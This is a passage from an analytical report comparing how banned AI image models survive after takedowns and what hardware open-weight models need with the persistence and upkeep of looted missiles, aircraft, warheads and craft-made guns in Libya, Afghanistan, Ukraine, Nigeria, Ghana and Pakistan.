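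Users had started saving the models before the ban, organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May when Civitai signalled that its rules would change. When Civitai announced the ban, it gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who had moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

There had been a similar rush in April. Wang and colleagues found that the archive site added a large batch of Civitai models on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They interpret this as the models' makers moving their work there, though so many arrivals on one day could also mean that a few archivists imported the models in bulk. Either way, the restriction seems to have prompted more copying.

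Roughly one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months. Many of the rest probably survived on private disks, and some were likely on other sites, but people could no longer download them from Civitai. Full recall, as defined earlier, failed, but partial recall had some success. One in ten may understate what users could still get, because archivists had reason to save the most popular models first.

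### How long the copies stayed on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content created without the subject's explicit consent. The models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025 Hugging Face had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the users who had uploaded the most.

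About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone, and that the site hosted many other tools of the same kind. Nobody seems to have tracked the 5,000 models individually, so there is no figure for how long a typical copy lasted.

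Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence of longer survival. At the end of May 2026, a year after the ban, people could still use the archive site to reach 997 models that were no longer on Civitai. These made up 11.99% of the archive's entries in the study. The share of all banned models that survived may be different, because the archive's collection is not a full list of what Civitai deleted. The 997 also include restricted models other than those of real people.

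### Did the ban reduce use?

No study has measured this directly. When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media predicted that it would "significantly hamper" the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least temporarily. That prediction is plausible but uncertain.

The closest evidence concerns a different shock a few weeks earlier. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites shut down after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much deepfake activity each site would have had without the two events,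 based on the amount of other pornography there. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites. Posts and requests increased, and in some cases new contributors arrived.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved elsewhere and did not shrink. This is plausible, but their data don't quite establish it. An increase on three sites doesn't show that the total stayed the same, because some users of the closed site may have given up. The increase on one of the three sites began before the House vote, so something else may have contributed to it.

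Civitai's ban also fell within the study period. If it had cut off these communities' supply of tools, their activity would probably have shown a sustained drop by September, and it did not. This is only weak evidence about the ban, since its effect is mixed up with those of the bill and the closure. Users could also keep making any number of images with adapters they had already downloaded, without returning to Civitai.

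The opposing argument is that small obstacles stop many people. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, point out that many people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may not bother to look somewhere obscure for a copy of the model. They compare this with film and music piracy, where determined pirates can always find a copy, and cite research which found that removing links to pirated works from search results still raised legal sales by 11–14%.

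The comparison with film piracy is helpful but imperfect. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but no legal substitute exists for a sexual image of a classmate, so a user seeking one might search longer or give up. That user could also train a new adapter, which Hawkins and colleagues say can be done in around 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, though this takes more skill and effort than downloading one.

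The ban probably reduced casual use by an unknown amount and did little to stop committed users. Deleting the adapters may have considerably helped a minor internet personality whose adapter only a few people had downloaded. It would have helped a film star much less, because the adapters depicting her were more likely to have been copied elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of survival

Full recall fails when many people hold copies of a model, because at least one copy is likely to survive. Suppose that n people each hold a copy, and that each has a probability q of losing it over some period, through deletion or disk failure. If the losses are independent, the probability that all the copies disappear is qⁿ. With 100 holders and a q of one half, that is about 8 in 10³¹, which is effectively zero.

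Civitai recorded 15 million downloads of 35,000 models, an average of about 430 each. If 430 people held an adapter and each had a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance of losing every copy would be about 1.3%. With 20 holders, it would be 82%. Downloads were certainly very uneven, so popular adapters are almost sure to survive somewhere, while some obscure ones may already be gone.

The most popular files are far above this range. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists Civitai's thirty most downloaded adapters, each with more than 150,000 downloads. Most of them do not depict a particular person. If one downloader in a thousand kept a file with 150,000 downloads, about 150 copies would remain.

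The formula also leaves out new copies made by surviving holders. If three holders each have a 20% chance of losing their copy in any year and never replace a lost one, there is a 71% chance that all three copies are gone after ten years. If they check once a year and restore any missing copies from the remaining ones, that chance falls to 8%. An organised archive with very few members can therefore preserve a model.

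The formula's biggest error is assuming that copies are lost independently. Suppose all 100 copies are on one hosting company's servers, and the company has a probability c of failing or deleting them all. The chance of total loss is then c + (1 − c)qⁿ, which can't fall below c however large n is. The following table uses invented probabilities to show how much a shared cause raises the chance of total loss.

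| Situation with 100 copies | Calculation | Chance that every copy vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder independently has a 50% chance of losing the copy | 0.5¹⁰⁰ | 8 in 10³¹ |
| The same, but all copies are on one host with a 1% chance of deleting everything | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |
| The same host has 95 copies, and 5 are on private disks | About 0.01 × 0.5⁵ | 3 in 10,000 |
| No shared host, but a 10% chance that everyone loses interest, after which each holder has a 99% chance of deleting the copy | About 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 4 in 100 |

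Putting all the copies on one host raises the chance of total loss by a factor of about 10²⁸. Adding another thousand copies on the same host would not noticeably reduce that risk, but moving five copies to private disks cuts it by a factor of 32. The number of independent storage locations therefore matters much more than the number of copies. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of locations because they don't include where people keep the files or whether they keep them.

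### Dependence on a few hosts

Public copies of withdrawn image models are highly concentrated. The archive site studied by Wang and colleagues stores its files mainly on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 repositories, or project folders, belonging to only 424 accounts. About a third of these repositories held more than 100 model files each, and two contained an identical set of 9,982 files.

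The 424 accounts all depend on Hugging Face, so they are effectively a single holder if the company decides to delete the files. It could break thousands of the archive's links in a day. It could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded, and some of those people would presumably upload them again, but they would need another host willing to store a very large collection for free.

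Wang and colleagues propose that hosting sites share identifiers or digital fingerprints of the models they ban, so that a model deleted from one site does not simply reappear on another. This would catch exact copies, but altered versions are harder to catch because even a small change to a file gives it a different fingerprint. The proposal also needs the main hosts to take part, and the archive site publishes no content rules or takedown procedure. A host's technical ability to delete a model also doesn't mean that anyone has the legal power to make it do so.

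Relying on one host can also cut off users who have done nothing wrong. China has banned Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Such a ban makes every model on the site, harmful or not, harder to get in that country, but it doesn't delete any copies.

### Very large files

Fewer people can keep a copy of a large model than of a small one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while one of the adapters on Wagner and Cetinic's list is labelled as 1 megabyte. An enthusiast can easily save thousands of adapters but would have to buy extra disks to keep several versions of the largest models.

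Large file size probably reduces the number of casual copies by a lot, but it is less clear that it threatens a model's survival. A model of 810 gigabytes still fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Those who keep one are also more likely to be companies, universities and hosting services that make backups, so each is less likely to lose it. File size limits easy access to a model more than it limits the model's survival, and running the largest models takes far more equipment than storing them.

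### Missing software and missing labels

Weights are useless without a program that can load them, and an adapter also needs the model it was made for. Nearly three quarters of the models that Wang and colleagues found depend on three families of base model. If those base models disappeared, thousands of adapters would stop working at once. But they are among the most widely copied image models, so this is unlikely. The programs that load the models are small files that people can copy just as freely.

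Labels may be a more serious weakness. The users who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face gave them generic names, apparently to hide their purpose. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of the archive's repositories had a missing or empty description. This helps the files escape moderators, but it also stops ordinary users from finding them by searching Hugging Face, so those users depend on a separate index that identifies each file.

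If that index disappeared, the files would still exist, but most of them would be unlabelled. Many adapters also respond best to trigger words in the user's request, and 77% of the models in Wang and colleagues' study list such words publicly. Someone who found an unlabelled file would not know its trigger words. Taking down an index could therefore make a collection much harder to use without deleting any weights, at least until somebody restored a saved copy.

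### Loss of interest

People also delete models because they no longer want them. This may be the most powerful shared cause of loss, since it can affect every holder at about the same time and backups don't protect against it. Many users had little interest in Stable Diffusion 2, for example, whose developer had filtered adult images out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 variants of it on Civitai with a sexual-content tag, compared with 37,075 for the first version. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to the gap, but few people who wanted sexual images would have bothered to save the second version from a takedown.

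A ban can prompt people to preserve a model. Hundreds of people joined the effort to save Civitai's models because those models were about to disappear. A dangerous model that governments tried to suppress might well attract people dedicated to preserving it too, and judging by the arithmetic, it would probably need only a few of them.

People probably lose interest in a model most often because a better one has come out. The old weights may then become rare or even vanish, while their capabilities remain available in the newer model.

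## What leaked weapons and downloaded models need to keep working

A looted missile may have a dead battery, and someone with a complete copy of a very large model may not have a computer that can run it. Neither the missile nor the model is of any use until its owner can get a working battery or a capable enough computer.

### Libya's shoulder-fired missiles

Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles were among the most feared weapons in Libya's depots in 2011, because one person can carry one and use it to bring down an airliner. The Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles* (2015) uses data that US State Department contractors collected at about 80 ammunition sites. The data showed that Libya had received at least 17,546 of these missiles, nearly all of them Soviet-designed Strela-2Ms.

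That figure covers deliveries between 1973 and 1986, and fewer missiles were left in 2011. Libyan forces had fired some in training and combat, NATO bombed some of the depots during the war, and recovery teams later collected some of the rest. In 2013 a British official estimated that between 3,000 and 12,000 were still missing.

In the four years after the looting, there were no documented attacks with such missiles on airliners in North Africa, although even 3,000 missiles could do enormous damage. The only documented hit on any aircraft in the region came in January 2014, when a group in Sinai struck an Egyptian military helicopter and killed five soldiers, apparently with a newer model that Libya is not known to have owned. The Small Arms Survey concluded that the spread of Libya's missiles had "little discernible effect" on the illicit use of such weapons in the region.

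One reason is that a missile can't be fired without a launcher and a battery, and governments usually buy several missiles for each launcher. Looters then separated the parts further. Photographs from 2011 show militia members on patrol with missiles but no launchers, and others holding the launch tube upside down. UN investigators examined trafficked Libyan systems in four countries, and their records list 32 missiles or launch tubes, 29 batteries and only four launchers in total. Launchers are reusable, so four could serve all 32 missiles if they were in the same place, but a group with missiles and no launcher can't fire any of them.

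These missiles also have a limited shelf life, estimated at 10 to 20 years, and the newest Strela-2Ms in Libya were about 25 years old when the uprising began. Poor storage and rough handling speed up their decay, and photographs show missiles and batteries stacked on the ground, caked with dirt or badly corroded. UN and private teams examined 499 launch tubes in 2012 and 2013 and found about a quarter of them wrecked, partly because of the NATO bombing. Some systems may never have worked. A Libyan official told a bomb-disposal technician that many had arrived with defective batteries, and that a team from eastern Europe had come to help find replacements.

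This evidence doesn't show that most of the missiles had stopped working. The State Department's contractors thought many looked to be in excellent condition, though they didn't say whether the missiles worked. In 2014 UN investigators reported that components tested by experts were "still serviceable despite their age", but they didn't say how many components the experts had tested or what share had passed.

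Uncertainty about whether a missile will work may have discouraged attacks. Planning an attack on an aircraft takes time and exposes a group to capture, and most armed groups in the region probably have nobody who can tell a working missile from a dud. The Basque separatist group ETA tried repeatedly to shoot down the Spanish prime minister's plane in 2001, but its Strela-2 missile failed to launch.

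Factors other than decay also limited the threat from Libya's looted missiles. The Strela-2 was never very effective, and anti-Soviet fighters in Afghanistan hit their targets with only about 3% of the ones they fired. Libyan armed groups wanted to keep their missiles as political leverage, and many commanders feared attacks on airliners because their own families flew on them. It is hard to say how much the missiles' condition mattered. The Libyan case shows that a count of looted missiles can greatly overstate the threat, but a few working systems in the hands of a capable group would still have been dangerous.

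### Aircraft in Afghanistan and warheads in Ukraine

An aircraft depends more on people than a missile does. Chávez and Swed thought journalists were largely wrong to worry that a terrorist group had gained an air force when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. The previous government's air force had relied on foreign contractors for much of its maintenance, and those contractors left with the Americans. American troops also disabled many aircraft at Kabul airport before leaving.

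The Taliban have flown some captured helicopters despite lacking a supplier of spare parts, and one Black Hawk crashed during training in Kabul in September 2022. An owner who can't buy parts can take them from other aircraft of the same type. This keeps some aircraft flying, but the fleet shrinks with every serious fault, so the Taliban would find it much harder to run an air force than to fly a few helicopters.

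When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, for use on long-range missiles and bombers. This was nominally the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not simply fire the missiles. It also lacked a full system for maintaining the warheads, because the plants that made and serviced them were in Russia. Warheads need regular servicing, partly because some of their materials decay. Tritium, a radioactive gas used in many of them, decays by half about every 12 years.

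Ukraine had a large missile industry, and its experienced engineers had physical access to many of the weapons. They might eventually have replaced the electronic controls, in which case the codes would have caused only a delay. The lack of maintenance would have become a worse problem each year unless Ukraine built an expensive new industry. Nobody found out whether Ukraine could have solved either problem, because it agreed to give up the warheads and sent the last of them to Russia in 1996.

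Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run an ordinary open-weight model, which has no equivalent of a launch code. Some researchers have proposed locks on AI chips that would work much like launch codes.

### Why rifles stay in use

Rifles need little outside support except a regular supply of ammunition. The known arms shipments from Libya to Syria were mainly ammunition, according to Marsh, which suggests the rebels valued a steady supply of it for the guns they had at least as much as new guns.

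Ammunition runs out faster than a missile battery decays, but it is much easier to replace. Many countries make standard cartridges and many traders sell them, so a fighter who loses one supplier can look for another. A Strela-2 battery fits only one family of missiles, and in 1991 only Moscow could supply the launch codes for the nuclear missiles in Ukraine. Needing an input is therefore a serious obstacle when it has few suppliers and no substitutes, even if the owner needs it only once.

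Running a downloaded model takes mostly ordinary commercial goods. It requires memory to hold the weights, accelerators to do the arithmetic, electricity, software and somebody to set it all up. People buy the same hardware and software for games, offices and scientific research, so sellers have no particular reason to ask what model a customer plans to run. The difficulty is getting enough, and the amount needed varies enormously between models.

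### How much memory a model needs

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer has to read a large share of the model's weights. It can do this quickly only if the weights are in the accelerator's own memory. The amount of memory they take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to four bits each. This rounding, called quantization, cuts the memory needed by about three quarters but makes the model somewhat less accurate. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) found that four-bit versions of two small models scored about 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the 16-bit originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

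A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that Knoop and Holtmann price at about $2,000, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit in half of it.

The computer also needs memory for data other than the weights. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how large a model could fit on a gaming GPU. It assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, slightly more than four bits, as is typical in practice. It allowed about 7 gigabytes for the cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far, and 2 gigabytes for the running software. On these assumptions, the 32-billion-weight model needs about 26.5 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion weights.

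The cache allowance covers a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimates would need a cache of about 16 gigabytes. The 32-billion-weight model would then not fit unless the user also compressed the cache or accepted slower answers.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is near the other extreme. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, which the company distributes in a four-bit format, so they take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Many data-centre accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so holding the weights alone would take 18 of them.

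Solaiman and colleagues say that inference usually takes about 20% more memory than the weights do, which would raise the number of accelerators needed from 18 to 21. At their early 2025 price of $25,000 each, 18 accelerators would cost $450,000, not including servers. Fewer chips are needed if each has more memory. Ten NVIDIA H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, could hold the weights for about $320,000.

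Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators. That recommendation is for serving the model efficiently, probably to many users at once, so a single user could manage with fewer.

### Running a large model slowly

A user willing to accept slower output could do without most of the 18 accelerators. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card says that about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. The user still needs the whole model, because the next token may use different experts, but could keep the inactive ones on a disk.

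At four bits each, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes. If the computer has to fetch all the active weights for every token from a fast disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second, each token takes about 7.4 seconds. A 1,000-token answer would then take about two hours, and a task in which the model wrote a million tokens would take 86 days.

This rough calculation leaves out weights that could stay in memory between tokens, so a real system might be several times faster. It shows that the effect of scarce hardware depends on the use. Someone who wants one answer to a difficult question may be able to wait until the evening, but searching large amounts of software for flaws would probably require the accelerators.

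*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that releasing a leading model would give better tools to the best attackers but not to every teenager on the internet, because so few people can obtain the hardware for it. This argument is good for the months after a release but weaker over several years, because newer models can often do the same work on much less hardware.

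### How far a single gaming GPU trails the frontier

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one gaming GPU take 6 to 12 months to match the best models of any kind. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of several tests, about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences.

The longest of these lags may be closest to what people experience in ordinary use. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer than test scores suggest.

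Epoch AI doesn't appear to have repeated the gaming-GPU estimate since. *Open-weight models*, a list of its work up to October 2026, includes newer estimates only for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. These figures include models far too large for a gaming GPU, so the lag for models that can run on one is presumably longer.

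Some evidence suggests that small models have kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), published on Hugging Face by a community member, tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.

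The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. That rate is hard to interpret, because a score of 20 on such an index doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 10. But the improvement is large, and almost all of it came from better models. One of these, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it would also fit on an RTX 5090. The scores are for uncompressed models, and the author expects four-bit copies to score one to three points lower.

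The amount of hardware needed for a given level of capability therefore falls quickly as long as developers keep releasing models. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds, a gaming GPU will be able to run models that match today's best on tests within about a year. The owners of Libya's missiles, by contrast, needed the same launchers and batteries in 2015 as in 2011. But this improvement depends on institutions too, because if companies stopped training new models, people would have to use the ones they already had.

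### Electricity, software and an operator

Knoop and Holtmann found that a single RTX 5090 running an eight-billion-weight model drew between 309 and 390 watts, depending on the task. At 350 watts, a card running all day uses 8.4 kilowatt-hours, less than a third of what an average American home uses. The rest of the computer also draws power, but a small petrol generator could run the whole machine.

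Kimi K3 needs much more electricity. NVIDIA rates the most powerful version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 18 of them could draw 12.6 kilowatts, and the servers and cooling might double that. This is too much for an ordinary wall socket, but the diesel generators that hotels and hospitals keep for power cuts can supply it. A group that can afford the accelerators can probably afford a generator, though getting fuel for it during a war might be harder.

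Software is an obstacle mainly when a model or chip is new. Kimi K3's design differs so much from earlier ones that existing programs for running models could not handle it properly. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the developers of one such program, SGLang, worked with Moonshot AI and NVIDIA to have support ready on the day of release. Without such specialist work, the weights would have been much harder to use.

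Once the software exists, it can be easy to use. Knoop and Holtmann published a package that contains everything needed to repeat their tests, and anyone with a compatible GPU can start it with a single command. A computer that already runs a model will keep running it without updates, provided nothing breaks. Old software becomes a problem when a chip breaks and the owner has to replace it with a newer type that the software doesn't support.

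The operator's skill matters more for large models than for small ones. Running a model across 18 accelerators means connecting several servers and dividing the work between them, and a fault in one can stop the rest. Many engineers in companies and universities know how to do this, but ordinary chatbot users don't. Running a small model on a gaming GPU is much easier, and Solaiman and colleagues note that well-designed interfaces let people without a technical background complete technical tasks. A Black Hawk owner has no such interface and still needs a pilot and mechanics.

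### How fast accelerators fail

Published failure rates come mostly from training, where thousands of chips work together for weeks and a single fault can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. If each interruption had permanently destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 17% a year.

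The true loss was probably much lower. Many interruptions don't involve the accelerator, and engineers can often fix them by restarting the job or replacing a cable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists the causes of interruptions for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions, faults in their computing parts caused 7.4%, and smaller GPU faults caused about another 1%.

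Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, there was about one interruption a year for every ten GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused about three interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. The rate of permanent failure was presumably lower, since some of the faulty chips would have been put back into use.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), by contrast, cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI systems, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Those failures may become permanent if the vendor goes out of business or can't get parts. The rate at which chips become unusable could therefore rise sharply when supply fails, even if chips break no more often.

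None of these figures measures how many accelerators are permanently lost each year. A simple formula can still show how much the answer matters. If a fraction r of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ.

At an illustrative loss rate of 9% a year, about 39% of the chips (0.91¹⁰) would be left after ten years. Half would be gone after a little more than seven years.

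| Assumed permanent loss | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Working after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 17% a year | 39% | 16% | 2% |
| 2% a month | 30% | 9% | Under 1% |

The last row is too pessimistic. It uses the lower end of IBM's range and treats every failure as permanent, but owners would take working parts from broken machines, as they do with helicopters. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. Old chips may fail more often, which would make the later figures too high. But most of the data come from accelerators that run under heavy load all day, and someone who runs a model for an hour each evening would probably wear out a chip much more slowly.

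Chip failures also affect large models more than small ones, because a large model needs many chips working at once. If 9% of chips fail each year, the owner of a single gaming GPU has a 91% chance that it still works after a year. Someone with just the 18 accelerators needed for Kimi K3 has an 18% chance that all of them still work (0.91¹⁸). Spares solve most of this problem. An owner who starts with the 64 accelerators that Moonshot AI recommends would expect to have 18 left after about 13 years, though the servers and the connections between them would also have to last.

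### If one country breaks down

If the state broke down in a single country, few of these limits would be permanent, because people could still bring in chips from abroad. A 32-billion-weight model needs only one gaming GPU, which fits in a rucksack. Kimi K3 needs racks of data-centre accelerators, which are heavier, more expensive and easier for a supplier to trace, so a country in chaos would probably be a poor place to run it.

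The user of a downloaded model may not need to bring in any hardware. Knoop and Holtmann ran all their tests on gaming GPUs rented through VAST.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines to strangers. Somebody in a country without a working government could do the same with an internet connection and a way to pay. There is no good equivalent for weapons, since nobody in Mali could have fired a missile from a launcher in another country.

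Renting puts the user back within reach of an institution, because the marketplace can close the user's account and a foreign court may be able to demand the marketplace's records. Renting is therefore most useful to people who have no reason to hide what they are doing, or who expect nobody to look.

Skilled operators might be harder to replace than chips, since engineers who can run large systems would be among those most able to emigrate. But a generator and one competent operator may be enough to run a small model.

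### If the supply of chips fails everywhere

If chip production stopped across much of the world, imports would only move existing chips between owners, and rental prices would rise as more people competed for fewer machines. The wear formula would then apply to the whole stock of chips.

Suppose the world had a million data-centre accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If 9% were lost each year, about 389,000 would still work after ten years. At 18 chips per copy, they could run more than 21,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once. Even if only 1% of the original million survived, they could run about 550. A decade without new chips could therefore make the use of large models much rarer without ending it.

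Governments and large companies own most of the big clusters and could outbid other buyers for chips, especially if accelerators became important to national security. Small groups would have more success with gaming GPUs, which are spread across millions of homes and can run separately. Training new models, which takes far more chips than inference, would probably suffer before inference on either kind of hardware.

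A long chip shortage would at least remove the need to update software, because with no new types of chip, old software would still run on the surviving hardware. Owners could also keep spare accelerators switched off until they needed them. An unused chip probably ages slowly, unlike a Strela-2 missile's battery, which deteriorates even in storage.

Electricity could matter more than chips in the first months. A blackout stops every accelerator, however new, that lacks its own generator or solar panels, but only until power returns.

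## Making weapons locally after a state breaks down

People in many countries make guns in village workshops, where nobody could build a new AI accelerator. Researchers use the term "craft production" for making weapons largely by hand, in small quantities and usually outside state control. Looted stocks eventually run down, and a community that can make its own weapons is less affected by the loss of outside supplies.

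### What a gun workshop needs

Hays and Jenzen-Jones (2018) point out in *Beyond State Control* that modern firearms still rely on nineteenth-century engineering. A maker can therefore use ordinary metalworking tools and scrap or goods sold for other purposes. Makers usually copy a factory-made gun. Repeat buyers and people with enough skill are harder to find.

A weapons workshop can survive without a friendly government. During the Second World War, the Polish resistance made about 755 sub-machine guns in a workshop hidden beneath a legal chicken-wire business in German-occupied Warsaw.

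A workshop can also outlast the government that set it up. *Handmade and Deadly* (Nowak and Gsell, 2018) recounts how the breakaway government of Biafra organised blacksmiths into cooperatives during its war with Nigeria from 1967 to 1970. After Biafra lost, the Nigerian government disbanded the cooperatives and banned craft production. The blacksmiths kept working in secret, and people in the same area were still making guns in 2017.

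Skills mostly pass from person to person. One Nigerian pistol maker trained for more than a year under an experienced producer, and has since trained three people and taken on two more apprentices. Only a few of the 23 makers in the study learned from the internet, and those few had already learned general metalwork at technical training centres.

Stocker's *Artisan Small Arms Production in Sub-Saharan Africa* repeats a story about a Ghanaian blacksmith who built his first assault rifle after a month of learning. Stocker wrote the paper as a graduate intern and relied heavily on anecdotes, but the story is compatible with the Nigerian case if the blacksmith was already a skilled metalworker.

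Ghana also shows that craft production doesn't require a state to break down. It has a working government and one of the largest gun-making industries in West Africa. Stocker cites an estimate of at least 400 gunsmiths in southern Ghana, each able to make up to 80 guns a year, or about 32,000 in total. He also cites an estimate of 200,000 a year for the whole country. Nobody seems to know which estimate is more accurate, because the makers hide from the police.

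### How common craft weapons are, and how good

The broadest survey comes from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. *Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni, 2024) reports that 58 of the 80 countries that replied said people made or used craft weapons there. The survey defines craft weapons widely, including 3D-printed guns and blank-firing pistols converted to fire bullets.

Handguns were the most common type, reported by 44 countries, followed by shotguns, with 38. Only 15 countries reported sub-machine guns or machine guns, and five reported grenade launchers or mortars. The figure for launchers and mortars is probably too low, since Hays and Jenzen-Jones found that armed groups make such weapons with some regularity in most conflict zones. More than half of the UN's members did not answer the questionnaire, and governments at war may have had more urgent priorities.

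The quality of craft guns varies widely. The crudest fire one shot and sometimes injure the user. The best copies, such as some pistols from the Philippine city of Danao, are good enough that police officers have recorded them as factory-made. Most craft guns are inaccurate and useful only at short range, but these limits matter less in a robbery than in combat.

In Britain, improvised, craft-produced and converted guns made up about 80% of those used in crime in 2011 and 2012, according to officials cited by Hays and Jenzen-Jones. Britain has strict gun laws and a government able to enforce them. Like poor villagers in Nigeria, its criminals used such guns because they couldn't easily get anything better. People have less need of home-made guns where war has filled a region with factory-made rifles, as in Afghanistan. When a state breaks down, a large supply of looted guns can therefore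 reduce craft production for a time, even though the police who would have closed the workshops are gone.

### How much Nigerian gun crime involves craft weapons

Nowak and Gsell asked police, other officials and knowledgeable locals, such as traditional leaders, what share of gun crimes in their state involved craft weapons. Their answers averaged 32% in Adamawa, 48% in Anambra, 62% in Benue and 69% in Plateau. These figures are opinions from only 59 people across four states and the capital, not counts from crime records, and Nowak and Gsell advise using them with caution.

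Other measures give a rough check, though each covers something different.

| Measure in Nigeria | Craft-produced share |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of gun crimes, four states, 2017 | 32–69% |
| Weapons seized by police, January–May 2017 | 49% (287 of 584) |
| Weapons in newspaper reports of seizures, 2014–2017 | 74% (1,150 of 1,559) |
| Rural civilian gun owners who have a craft weapon | 17% |
| Urban civilian gun owners who have a craft weapon | 10% |

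The interview estimates seem at least plausible given the seizure figures. The seizure figures may overstate the share of craft weapons in crime, because police can target owners of illegal home-made guns more easily than owners of licensed ones. The much lower shares among civilian owners come from a household survey, in which people had reason not to report illegal guns.

Adamawa's share is low even though its gunmakers reported a strong rise in demand because of the war with Boko Haram. One possible explanation is that the war also brought more military rifles into the state, giving criminals there a better choice of weapons.

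Price is a large part of the appeal of craft-made guns. On the black market, a craft-made copy of an AK-47 cost $133 to $177, compared with $1,034 to $1,330 for a factory-made one. None of the makers was producing ammunition, so their customers bought it from licensed dealers, smugglers or members of the security forces who sold their stocks. A Nigerian village that can replace its guns without outside help would therefore still have difficulty replacing its ammunition.

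Demand also depends on security. In Anambra, where the police presence had increased, makers reported that demand had fallen sharply, partly because people felt safer and partly because makers feared arrest. Eleven of the 23 makers said they could switch to other work, such as producing farm tools, while the other twelve thought this would be difficult.

### More than a century of gunmaking in Darra Adam Khel

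Darra Adam Khel is a town in a tribal area of north-western Pakistan where the country's ordinary laws and police had little reach until recently. Its craftsmen have copied firearms for more than a century, first under British rule and then under Pakistan. Hays and Jenzen-Jones say that the town now makes copies of modern military rifles, and that Taliban insurgents, private militias and government personnel have all used its guns.

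Gunmaking in this part of Pakistan began mainly for community defence and later became a business. Customers could choose among many makers, and specialists could earn a living finishing or engraving guns that others had built. In the nearby Peshawar district, a reported 200 workshops supplied some 1,900 arms shops, according to Small Arms Survey's *Craft Production of Small Arms* (2011).

The state's weakness protected this trade, but a working wider economy also kept it going. The makers bought materials and tools from that economy, and many of their buyers came from outside. Darra shows that gunmaking can last for generations under weak government, but it is less informative about what would happen if trade failed too.

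### The Islamic State's factories

The Islamic State, a jihadist group that captured much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, made weapons on a larger scale than any village workshop could. Investigators visited six of its plants near Mosul between 11 and 16 November 2016, days after Iraqi forces retook the area. Conflict Armament Research's *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016) describes more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds at various stages of production. Another 500 or so finished rounds had turned up on the battlefield, most with labels from the previous month. The investigators estimated that the group had made tens of thousands of rounds in the months before the battle.

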